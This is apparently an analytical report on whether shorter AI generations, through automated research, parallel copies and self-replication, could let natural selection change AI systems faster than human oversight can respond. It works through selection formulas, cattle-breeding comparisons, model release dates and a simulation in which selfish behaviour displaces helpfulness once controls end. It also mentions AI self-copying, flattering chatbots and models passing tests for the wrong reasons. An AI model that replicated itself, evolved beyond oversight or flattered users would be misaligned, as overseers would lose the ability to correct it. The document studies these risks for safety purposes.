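# Shrinking AI generation times under automated AI research and self-replication

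## What is a generation for an AI system, and why does its length matter?

Natural selection is the process by which traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Biologists developed the theory to explain living things, but its logic doesn't depend on cells or genes. For more than thirty years, a few scientists have asked whether it also applies to computer programs and, more recently, to artificial intelligence.

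Generation length matters largely because selection acts once per generation. A population with a new generation every day goes through as many generations in one year as a population with yearly generations does in 365 years. The people who oversee AI systems (developers who test them before release, outside evaluators and regulators) would still need days or months to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. If AI generations became short enough, selection might change AI systems faster than anyone could notice and correct the changes.

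Those generations could become shorter if AI systems take over the research that produces the next AI systems, if thousands of copies of one system work side by side, or if AI systems set up working copies of themselves on new machines without human help. Whether any of this would shorten generations depends on what counts as a generation, which is less obvious for an AI system than for a fruit fly.

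### The conditions for natural selection

The usual starting point is a list by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology and behaviour.
- **Differential reproduction.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
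- **Inheritance.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. (In a 1978 version Lewontin asked instead that offspring resemble their parents in the traits themselves, which is the easier form to apply to AI.)

He wrote that a population will evolve while all three conditions hold. Philosophers have since found exceptions in both directions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects. In some cases, all three conditions hold but the population does not evolve, because selection keeps several variants in a stable balance. The conditions are therefore more useful as a guide to where to look for selection than as a strict law.

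Lewontin's account is useful outside biology because it assumes so little. It specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. It also doesn't require individuals to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

He also described test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which the "individuals" were bare molecules of RNA, copied by an enzyme. Some copies had errors, and some of those errors helped. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Because these doubling times are so short, a mutant that starts in equal numbers with the original will outnumber it by roughly 42,000 to 1 after an hour, as long as the supplies last.

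A generation is one round of reproduction in which offspring inherit traits from a parent and can differ from it. Generation time is the average time between rounds, which in humans is 20 to 30 years. It affects how fast a whole population evolves, but selection can also act on generation time itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which two variants leave the same number of offspring on average, but one takes half the time and so takes over the population. Other things being equal, a line of AI systems with a shorter generation time than its rivals would also gain on them.

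### Three things that can reproduce

"An AI system" is an ambiguous phrase here, because at least three different things could count as the parent and the offspring.

One way to define a generation is by the trained model, which is a large file of weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. Each successor has new weights, and the chain of successive models is a lineage. A developer may train the successor starting from its predecessor's weights or from scratch. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that even models trained from scratch meet the inheritance condition for natural selection, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. That seems right, although it means that some of the inherited traits belong to the developer's methods.

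Another candidate is the agent program, meaning the code, prompts and stored memory around a model that let it use tools and pursue tasks. A person or the agent itself can rewrite a prompt without changing the model's weights, and the rewritten version can be the parent of the next. Biologists and computer scientists who discuss AI evolution have begun to treat this layer as a separate candidate. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators assess the evolvability of the whole agentic system around a model, in addition to the usual assessment of the model's capabilities and biases.

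The last is the running copy, one instance of a model in operation. An operator can start thousands of copies from a single set of weights.

| What reproduces | What the offspring inherit | What can vary | Rough length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lineage | The parent's weights, or only its architecture, data and training methods | Almost anything about the model's behaviour | Months for a leading model; hours or days for a small adjustment to an existing one |
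| Agent program | Code, prompts, stored memory | The same things, while the weights stay fixed | Minutes to days |
| Running copy | Identical weights | Nothing, unless something alters the weights or the agent program | Seconds to hours |

The times in the last column are order-of-magnitude figures, meant to show how widely the rows differ. They were not measured for this comparison.

The bottom row has the shortest times, but it also gives evolution the least variation to act on, because it involves making identical copies. In biology, errors in copying genes supply variation, as *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* points out. Computers copy files exactly, or nearly so, and routinely check for errors and repair them. A thousand copies of one model are therefore still a single variant, and starting them does not yet count as a generation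 under the definition above.

Copying can still matter to selection. If two different models are in use and operators start more copies of the first, the first becomes more common, which is differential reproduction in Lewontin's sense. But once one variant has displaced the other, further copying changes nothing until new variation arrives, in practice from one of the top two rows.

Early computer viruses illustrate how a program can copy itself well without evolving naturally. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) recalled how a self-copying program spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, in the autumn of 1988 and brought computing to a standstill at many major universities and national laboratories. Yet the viruses of the time "do not evolve naturally", they wrote, because a random change to the program almost always breaks it. Viruses did have well-defined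 lineages, but human programmers created most of the new strains.

### The claim about generations

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made the best-known argument for worrying about speed. Biological selection often needs hundreds or thousands of years to change a population noticeably, but he expected no such delay for AI: "The important ingredient is not absolute time, but the number of generations that pass." He suggested that several AI generations could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. Programs can copy their own code and edit any part of it, and he imagined them making such edits hundreds or thousands of times per hour.

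A million generations in an 80-year life is one every 42 minutes, which is fast but imaginable for an agent program that rewrites its own prompts. A billion is one every two and a half seconds, about as long as a chatbot takes to write a sentence.

These are projections. They appear in a scenario that Hendrycks himself labelled fictional and speculative, and where he turned to the argument proper he was more restrained: a change on the scale that takes a natural species thousands of years might take place among AIs within a year. For a general audience Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, compared AI with fruit flies, in which scientists have seen meaningful evolutionary change in fewer than ten generations, and wrote that AIs could adapt faster still. (He went on to argue that selection would favour selfish AI systems, which is a separate claim about direction.)

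Lewontin's conditions don't refer to hours or years, so the central point about counting generations is sound, but it has two gaps.

A generation involves more than an edit. Selection can act on an edited program only if the edit changes how many successors the program leaves, and that difference takes time to appear. If a variant spreads because customers prefer it, the round of selection can't finish until some customers have tried it. Hardware speed therefore sets only the minimum length of a round, and most real rounds will be longer.

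Many generations do not guarantee much change. Hendrycks cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation in the population. Without variation the rate is zero, so even a billion rounds of exact copying would leave the population unchanged.

Farmer and Belin had also expected artificial life to evolve extremely fast, but because of how much could change in a single generation. They hardly discussed how long a generation would last. In Darwinian evolution, offspring differ from their parents at random, and whatever a parent learns in its lifetime dies with it. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have long-necked young. He was wrong about giraffes, but Farmer and Belin noted that his idea roughly fits human culture, where people pass on what they have learned and invent things on purpose.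 They estimated that cultural evolution took perhaps fifty thousand years to reach moon landings and nuclear weapons. Artificial organisms could also inherit what earlier generations had learned, and their bodies could be redesigned on purpose. In Farmer and Belin's version of the giraffe example, the giraffe realises that longer necks would be useful and engineers its offspring accordingly. At first humans would do the engineering, much as they revise the blueprints of cars. Later the artificial organisms might do it themselves.

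In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised the same idea in a published warning about what they call evolvable AI. According to the announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could inherit acquired traits and be improved by design, whereas living organisms have to wait for useful mutations.

So the speed of evolution is the change per generation multiplied by the number of generations per year. Hendrycks's argument mainly concerns the number of generations, and Farmer and Belin's the change in each one. Increasing one can reduce the other, since a carefully designed successor usually takes longer to make than a quick edit. As more of the change comes from design and less from selection, it becomes important to know who the designer is.

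### What has to be true for selection to outrun oversight

Getting from "AI generations could become short" to "selection could escape human control" takes five steps, and the conclusion needs all of them.

1. **Generations get shorter.** Automated research, parallel copies or self-replication must cut the time between rounds, despite the computing power and testing that each round consumes.
2. **Offspring differ, and the differences are heritable.** Exact copies fail here. So does a change that disappears when a session ends.
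3. **The differences affect reproduction.** Some variants must leave more copies or successors because of the trait in question. A quirk that makes no difference to whether anyone keeps, copies or builds on a system will spread or vanish by luck.
4. **People do not control the choice.** Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Shorter generations in a breeder's hands might simply mean faster breeding.
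5. **Oversight reacts too slowly.** Suppose an unwanted trait needs N generations to become common and each lasts a time T. People are too late if N × T is shorter than the time they need to notice the trait, decide and act. With N set at 100, purely for illustration, generations of six months give them 50 years. Generations of one day give them a little over three months.

The argument needs every step to hold at once for a single kind of thing, whether model lineage, agent program or running copy. Running copies multiply within seconds, which seems to satisfy the first step, but those copies are identical. Successive models differ a great deal, which satisfies the second, but they arrive months apart. The philosopher Samir Okasha found a similar gap in Lewontin's own list, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the parents that have many offspring are not the ones whose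 offspring resemble them, the population need not evolve.

Based on the table above, the agent program looks like the best candidate for the first two steps because its rounds are short and its changes persist. Whether it passes the remaining steps is an empirical question.

The steps are not independent either. In Hendrycks's scenario, competition pushes companies to check their AI systems less and less, which both weakens control over the choice and slows the reaction to trouble. Multiplying five moderate probabilities together may therefore give a negligible result that understates the chance of all five steps happening.

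In a response to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the same journal, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but disputed how near it is. He described present AI as "domesticated, not feral" in the title of his commentary. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues grant that the self-copying researchers have so far observed in AI systems did not itself come from evolution. They worry that a system able to replicate with heritable variation would make it possible for AI to evolve through natural selection rather than selection by humans.

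## How many generations does selection need, and how many have frontier models had?

The oversight calculation used 100 as a placeholder for N, the number of generations an unwanted trait needs to become common. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how populations change, has a formula for N. The result depends mostly on how much better the spreading variant reproduces than its rival, and ranges from fewer than 20 generations to more than 1,000.

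### The odds formula

Suppose two variants, A and B, reproduce by copying, and A leaves 110 offspring for every 100 left by the same number of B. A's proportional advantage per generation, here 0.1, is called the selection coefficient, s. Haldane (1924) defined a "coefficient of selection" to measure this kind of advantage in *Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, and geneticists have used some version of it ever since.

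The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the number of A divided by the number of B. Start with P individuals of A and Q of B, and let each B leave W offspring on average. The next generation contains P × W × (1 + s) of A and Q × W of B. Dividing one by the other cancels W, so the odds have gone from P/Q to (1 + s) × P/Q. Whether the whole population is growing or shrinking makes no difference. After t generations:

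odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)ᵗ

Turned round, this gives the waiting time:

t = ln(final odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(1 + s)

For a variant that starts as 1 individual in 1,000 to make up 99% of the population, its odds must rise from 1:999 to 99:1, a factor of 98,901. The next table gives the number of generations this takes, and how long they take if s doesn't depend on generation length.

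| Advantage per generation | Generations needed | At six months each | At one month each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 (twice as many offspring) | 17 | 8.5 years | 17 months | 17 days |
| s = 0.1 (10% more) | 121 | 60 years | 10 years | 4 months |
| s = 0.01 (1% more) | 1,156 | 578 years | 96 years | 3.2 years |

A tenfold smaller advantage takes roughly ten times as long, but the starting point matters much less. With s at 0.1, a variant that begins as one in a million needs 194 generations, compared with 121 for one that begins as one in a thousand. In the Evolution textbook's *Evolution Chapter 17 Answers*, a type with a 10% advantage that starts at 1 in 100,000 becomes as common as its rival after about 121 generations. This matches the 121 in the table because the variant's odds increase about 100,000-fold in both cases.

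(Some books define s as the loser's handicap instead of the winner's bonus, as LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* does. A handicap of 0.1 gives 110 generations where a bonus of 0.1 gives 121. The difference matters only when s is large.)

The shape of the rise matters as much as its length to anyone hoping to catch an unwanted trait early. With s at 0.1, the variant reaches 1% of the population after 25 generations, 10% after 50 and 50% after 73. If a generation lasts a month, the variant stays below 10% for about four years, then rises from 10% to 50% in under two years.

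LibreTexts describes a real case of selection with daily generations. Researchers infected a macaque with a monkey virus that carried part of HIV and gave the animal an antiviral drug 12 weeks later. A resistant mutant was undetectable in week 13, made up about 65% of the virus by week 16, and had entirely replaced the original by week 20. The textbook leaves the selection coefficient as an exercise. If the mutant began as one copy among about 150,000 when treatment started, the ratio of mutant to original virus grew about 280,000-fold in 28 generations, so the mutant left about 56% more offspring per day than the original. Selection took only weeks because the generations were short and the mutant's advantage was very large.

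The formula leaves out chance, which can decide the outcome in a small population or while a variant is still rare. It also assumes that s stays constant. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) simulates a mutant that grows faster than its rival only while there is room to grow. Its advantage shrinks to zero as the population fills its environment. An AI variant that spreads by seizing idle computing power might likewise lose its edge once none remains.

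### When shorter generations change nothing

The right-hand side of the table also assumes that a variant keeps the same advantage per generation when generations get shorter, which won't always be true.

Chevin distinguishes selection per unit of time from selection per generation. The second equals the first multiplied by the generation time, so a coefficient per hour for a bacterium and one per day for a worm must both be converted before they can be compared. In six of the nine articles he surveyed, readers could not calculate either measure because the researchers had reported only a ratio of growth rates.

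For AI, the distinction determines whether shorter generations speed up selection. Suppose customers slowly drift towards a more flattering chatbot, so that its odds against a plainer one rise by 10% every half-year. The developer then starts releasing a new version every day. If customers keep drifting at the old pace, the advantage per generation drops to about 0.05%, and the flattering chatbot needs some 22,000 generations to displace the plainer one, which still takes 60 years. Daily releases don't shorten this time because customers do the selecting, and their pace hasn't changed.

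An agent program might instead face an automatic test in every round, with the higher scorers becoming the parents of the next round. The advantage then arises each time the test runs, so a daily test selects 365 times a year and a half-yearly test selects twice. Shorter generations therefore speed up selection only to the extent that whatever does the selecting also speeds up. For s = 0.1, selection in a real case with daily generations could take anywhere from four months to 60 years.

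### What happened when cattle breeders shortened a generation

The odds formula follows one variant against another. Animal breeders usually want to shift a trait that varies by degrees, such as milk yield, and they use a different formula, the breeder's equation. *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle* and other texts on breeding give it per year:

yearly gain = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic spread ÷ generation interval

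Selection intensity is how far above average the chosen parents are, in standard deviations. Accuracy is how well the breeder's estimate of an animal's genetic merit matches its true merit, on a scale from 0 to 1. Genetic spread is the standard deviation of true merit across the herd. The generation interval is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born.

An example with invented figures shows how accuracy trades off against generation length. With an intensity of 2, an accuracy of 0.8 and a genetic spread of 100 kilograms of milk, each generation gains 160 kilograms. If a generation lasts seven years, that is about 23 kilograms a year. A quicker test might lower accuracy to 0.65 but shorten the generation to two and a half years. The gain per generation would then fall to 130 kilograms, but the gain per year would more than double, to 52 kilograms.

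Dairy breeders have done something close to this experiment. They used to judge a bull by his daughters' milk, which meant waiting for the daughters to be born, grow up and calve. From about 2008 they could instead estimate a young bull's merit from his DNA, a method called genomic selection. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, examined seven years of results in American Holstein cattle. The generation interval between bulls and the sons that succeeded them fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. For the mothers of bulls, it fell from about four years to nearly two and a half.

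The yearly gain in milk, fat and protein rose by roughly 50 to 100%. That is less than the near-threefold cut in the father-to-son interval might suggest, partly because the herd's progress also depends on the fathers and mothers of ordinary cows, and the interval did not fall equally for every pairing of parent and offspring. The chosen parents exceeded the average for these traits by almost the same margin as before, so most of the increase must have come from shorter generations. Yearly gains in fertility, lifespan and health, which are only weakly heritable and so hard to judge from an animal's own record, rose three- to fourfold, and much of that increase came from better choice of parents.

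*The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compares bulls of three breeds in French herds before and after breeders adopted genomic selection.

| Breed | Generation interval fell by a factor of | Yearly gain rose by | Implied gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.7 | 50% | 12% lower |
| Normande | 1.9 | 71% | 10% lower |
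| Holstein | 2.0 | 33% | about a third lower |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If nothing else had changed, halving the generation interval would have doubled the yearly gain. The gain rose by less than that in every breed, so each generation brought a smaller improvement than before.

Lower accuracy is one plausible reason. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* notes that estimates for young bulls are less reliable than daughter records, although stronger selection and faster turnover more than made up for this in North America. The same study found that genetic diversity fell. The average inbreeding coefficient of North American Holsteins, a measure of how much of an animal's two sets of genes is identical through shared ancestry, rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. Inbreeding reduces a herd's genetic spread, one of the terms that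 produce the gain.

The time a calf takes to mature also limits how short a generation can be, even with better DNA tests. *Generation intervals in the age of genomics*, in the trade magazine Hoard's Dairyman, put the minimum time for two generations, from a bull through his daughter to her son, at two years and eight months, down from around five years.

Most of the equation applies to a laboratory that breeds AI models. Intensity depends on how many candidates the developers compare, accuracy on how well their tests reflect what they want, and genetic spread on how much the candidates differ. The dairy breeders sped up mainly by replacing a slow test with a fast one, and a developer could speed up similarly by doing less evaluation before choosing the next model. But lower accuracy in selecting AI models creates a safety problem as well as slowing progress, because a less accurate test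 lets through more models that score well for the wrong reasons.

Traits the breeder isn't selecting for also change. Fertility, lifespan and health declined in Holsteins in the years before genomic selection. *In pursuit of a better world*, a paper on crop breeding, describes how a gain in one trait can come with a loss in another when the two are genetically linked, as yield and pest resistance sometimes are. Shorter generations speed up these side effects along with the intended change.

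### A simulation that needs centuries

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives some of the largest estimates so far of how long selection would take. It models a population of AI systems that differ in how often they help people when doing so reduces their own replication. Because people may prefer to restore helpful systems after a shared failure, selection favours a particular mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour.

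Most of their results assume that the AI population has already reached this favoured mixture. In an appendix they ask how long it takes to get there. Their lemma on the speed of selection says that if the favoured type starts out rarer than a rival, the average time it needs to draw level is at least

ln(rival's numbers ÷ favoured type's numbers) ÷ (difference in growth rates)

Each growth rate is the average logarithm of the growth factor per AI generation. This formula is the earlier odds formula with the difference in growth rates replacing ln(1 + s). With starting odds of 1 to 999 and a 10% advantage, the minimum is 73 generations, the same number found above for reaching half the population.

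Luck can hide the effect of selection for a long time. Lo and Zhao prove that the favoured type's average lead grows in proportion to the number of generations, while random fluctuations grow with its square root, so the lead eventually exceeds the fluctuations. One of their examples has a 5% chance of a shared failure in each generation and a 10% penalty for helping. With these figures, the type that does best helps half the time, and it outgrows a type that always helps by about 1.7% per generation. Because failures are rare but drastic, it takes around 95 generations for that average lead to become as large as the typical fluctuation from luck.

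Lo and Zhao began their main simulation of speed with equal numbers of 101 types, ranging from never helping to always helping. During the first 40 AI generations, the simulated humans penalised selfish behaviour and rewarded helpfulness. Then the controls ended, and Lo and Zhao recorded when the average behaviour first came within 0.05 of what selection now favoured. They ran three cases with different settings, each with 500 random sequences of failures. The median time ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, which they converted to 12 to 45 human generations. In all three cases, the share of helpful behaviour still averaged at least 87% over the first 50 AI generations after the controls ended, although the long-run figures were 48%, 38% and 20%.

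The times are long because the differences in growth are small, and they get smaller as the population nears its target. In the example with the 5% chance of failure, a type that helps 55% of the time grows only about 0.025% more slowly per generation than the best type. Selection is much faster in the same model when the difference is larger. If helping makes a type grow 5% more slowly per generation, and people reward helpful and selfish systems alike, the ratio of always-helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 generations.

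Lo and Zhao define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and they estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one today. They use 50 in the simulation. At that rate, a cycle lasts six or seven months, and the simulated change takes roughly 300 to 1,300 years.

With daily cycles, 600 to 2,200 generations would take between 20 months and six years. This holds only if nothing but the cycle length changes, and Lo and Zhao point out in a footnote that the chance of failure and the cost of helping are both defined per cycle. A 5% chance of failure per cycle means an average of one failure a decade with six-month cycles, but one every three weeks with daily cycles.

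If failures and the growth lost by helping both stay at the same rate per year, daily cycles don't speed up the change, for the same reason that the flattering chatbot still needed 60 years. In their simplest case, where people restore only helpful systems and help has no other source, the favoured share of helpful behaviour is the chance of failure in each cycle divided by the fraction of growth lost by helping. If failures stay at one a decade but helping reduces growth by 10% in every daily cycle, that share would fall from 50% to about 0.3%. Shorter generations can therefore change which behaviour selection favours, as well as how soon it arrives.

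Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions and warn against reading them as forecasts. The warning seems right for the simulated times too. But the simulation shows how slow selection can be when advantages are a percent or two and cycles last months.

### How many generations have there been?

The table below lists new versions in two of the best-known model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, up to June 2026. The dates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The GPT list starts with GPT-4, and the Claude list starts with Claude 3 Opus, the first model to overtake GPT-4.

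| GPT version | Date | Days since previous | Claude version | Date | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | – | Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 112 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 336 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 249 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 115 | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
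| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | | | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 |

That makes eight steps for GPT in just over three years and nine for Claude in a little over two. The list involves some judgement. It includes two GPT versions aimed at coding but leaves out smaller models, OpenAI's separate "o" series of reasoning models and interim versions such as GPT-4 Turbo. Including all of these would add more than a dozen models, although some, such as GPT-5 mini, came out on the same day as a larger model in the table. Both families also gained models after June. In a note on the AI tools they used, Lo and Zhao name a version 6.1 of ChatGPT, as well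 as Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which would take the Claude count to at least 12.

Model releases have become more frequent. The average gap between releases was 292 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 52 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The last five Claude gaps average 62 days. At 52 to 62 days per release, 150 to 210 model releases would fit into a human generation, which is above the top of Lo and Zhao's range. Even so, their 600 to 2,200 AI generations would take about 85 to 370 years.

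Epoch also measured how long each model led the whole field. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, and GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. From Claude 3 Opus onwards, 17 models took the lead up to June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error, so a stricter rule would lengthen several of the leads.

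A variant with twice the offspring of its rival also happens to need 17 generations to take over, but a change of leader is not a generation. Claude 3 Opus, for example, did not inherit GPT-4's weights when it overtook GPT-4. Epoch's figure is better evidence of how soon competitors overtake a developer that stops improving. At one change every seven weeks, 121 changes would take about 16 years.

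### Why release dates are a poor count of generations

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 came out 12 days apart, which is far too little time for Anthropic to have released one and then trained the other from it. Developers work on several models at once, so two that come out close together may be more like cousins than parent and child. This means the gap between releases can be much shorter than the generation time.

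Developers can also release a new version without training a new model from scratch. They build a large model in stages. Pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, teaches a network to predict huge amounts of text and produces a base model. Further training then shapes how the model answers, reasons and uses tools. A developer can repeat only these later stages on the same base and give the result a new version number. The Chinese models GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, which came out between August and December 2025, may be an example. Epoch lists the same estimated training compute for all three, 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Three separate runs from scratch could match by chance or by design, but a shared base seems more likely.

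Such a release still counts as a generation, though it is probably a smaller step than a full retraining. Releases may be coming faster partly because developers are taking more small steps instead of a few large ones. If so, the amount of change per year has risen less than the number of releases per year.

Variants that never leave the laboratory can raise the count. Between two releases, developers may train many candidates, test them, keep a few and build on those. This adds generations only when a surviving candidate becomes the parent of another batch. A hundred candidates trained side by side from one parent are a single generation, however many the developers discard, but they do increase the intensity of selection. If merit follows a bell curve, the best of 10 candidates is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it, so a hundredfold increase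 in candidates roughly doubles the intensity.

Outsiders can't count these internal rounds from release dates, but they could add many generations. If OpenAI had completed one round of choosing and modifying each week in the 259 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, there would have been 37 generations instead of five. Weekly rounds since GPT-4 would have produced 162 generations. Both figures are hypothetical and assume that every round builds on the one before.

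### How far "too few generations" holds

The same formula can run backwards, from the number of generations available to the advantage a variant would need.

| Rounds of selection | Where they might come from | s needed to go from 0.1% to 99% | s needed to go from 0.1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Claude releases up to June 2026 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 37 | Weekly rounds, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 (hypothetical) | 0.36 | 0.21 |
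| 162 | Weekly rounds, GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 (hypothetical) | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 365 | Daily rounds for a year | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If each public release counts as a generation, frontier models have had too few generations for a rare variant with an ordinary advantage to become common. Over nine generations, a selection coefficient (s) of 0.1 would raise a variant from 0.1% of the population to about 0.24%, and a variant that doubled its odds each generation would reach only about a third. To go from rare to nearly universal, it would have to leave more than three and a half times as many successors as its rival in every generation. With 12 releases instead of nine, the required s falls to 1.6, which is still enormous compared with selection in the wild.

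The claim is weaker for traits that are already common. A trait that starts at 10% needs an s of only about 0.28 to reach half the population in nine generations. There are perhaps ten serious model lineages, so a trait found in just one of them is already at 10%. In a population that small, the formula is a rough guide at best, because a company's bankruptcy or a bad product decision could change a trait's frequency more than years of steady selection.

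If developers do run weekly internal rounds, the claim fails for advantages above roughly 7% over the three years since GPT-4. If an agent program goes through daily rounds, each with a test or some other filter, the claim fails within a year for advantages above about 3%. Advantages of that size are not unusual, and the virus in the macaque had one of 56%.

The argument does not apply to deliberate selection. A developer who compares 1,000 candidates and builds the next model from the best one takes that candidate's traits from 0.1% of the population to 100% in a single generation, which corresponds to an infinite s. Those traits include ones the developer did not select for, such as a flaw that none of the tests covered.

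## How much could automated research shorten the time between models?

The weekly and daily rounds of selection in the last section were hypothetical. Whether a developer could run them depends on how long it takes to make one model from another, and how much of that time is spent on work that AI systems could do faster. AI systems already write code and run experiments at the leading laboratories. They can do much less to shorten the weeks spent training a finished design on thousands of chips or waiting to see how a new model behaves in testing.

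### One cycle from start to finish

A cycle starts with research and design, when researchers decide what to change, try their ideas on small models and write the code for the full training run. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use AI, describes this work as a chain of steps in which researchers design an improvement, write the tests and infrastructure for it, catch bugs, and build the ideas that work into a core model. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

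The main training run comes next. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson put its length at about three months for a leading model. The length follows from a division:

length of run = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations each chip completes per day)

Faster researchers can change these quantities only before the run starts, by developing an algorithm that needs fewer operations or code that keeps the chips busier.

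The model then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires chips as well as time for the attempts. If a practice task takes three hours, a round of practice on it takes at least three hours.

Developers then test the model for useful and dangerous abilities and for bad behaviour. Automated tests may take hours, while testing by outside experts or a trial with a few customers can take weeks. Release comes last, often in stages, but the model can help build its successor before then. The charts in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) list internal access to Claude Mythos Preview as a separate step before its launch.

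Adding up the stages gives the length of the cycle:

cycle time = research and design + main training run + further training + testing + release

Suppose research takes three months, the two kinds of training take two months together, and testing and release take one, so the cycle lasts six months. If AI systems make the research ten times faster, research takes 0.3 months and the cycle lasts 3.3 months. Even if research took no time, the cycle would still last three months.

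| Research becomes faster by a factor of | Cycle time | Whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 months | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.75 months | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 months | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.03 months | 2.0 |

The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If research became ten times faster, the variant with a 10% advantage that needed 121 generations to take over would do so in 33 years instead of 60, which would still give people decades to respond.

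The example overstates how much automation would shorten the cycle, because it treats research as pure labour, whereas researchers also wait for experiments to finish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If researchers spend one of the three months of research waiting for experiments, making their labour ten times faster leaves a cycle of 4.2 months.

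Stages can also overlap, which is one reason releases can come closer together than generations. But a successor that starts from its parent's finished weights has to wait for them.

### Getting from months to days

To bring the cycle down to days, a developer has to shorten the stages that faster research doesn't shorten. Updating an existing model instead of doing a new main training run saves the most time. Suppose research on an update takes three days with AI help, further training takes a week, and testing takes a month. The cycle then lasts 40 days, and three-quarters of that is testing. Cutting testing to two days brings the cycle down to 12 days.

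Some evidence suggests that AI systems can speed up this kind of update. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to further train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the model doesn't mention this. Without details, outsiders can't tell which stage got shorter.

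More efficient algorithms would shorten the training itself. One estimate collected by Cunningham and colleagues is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 60 days now would take 20 days on the same chips next year, about a week the year after, and about two days the year after that.

So far developers have mostly used such savings to build stronger models. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to another estimate in the same collection, so each year's leading run has become bigger as well as more efficient. A developer who wanted short runs would have to accept a smaller improvement from each one. Selection could still act on such small steps, since successors need to differ from their parents but don't have to be better. But a company has little reason to pay for a training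 run that doesn't produce a better model.

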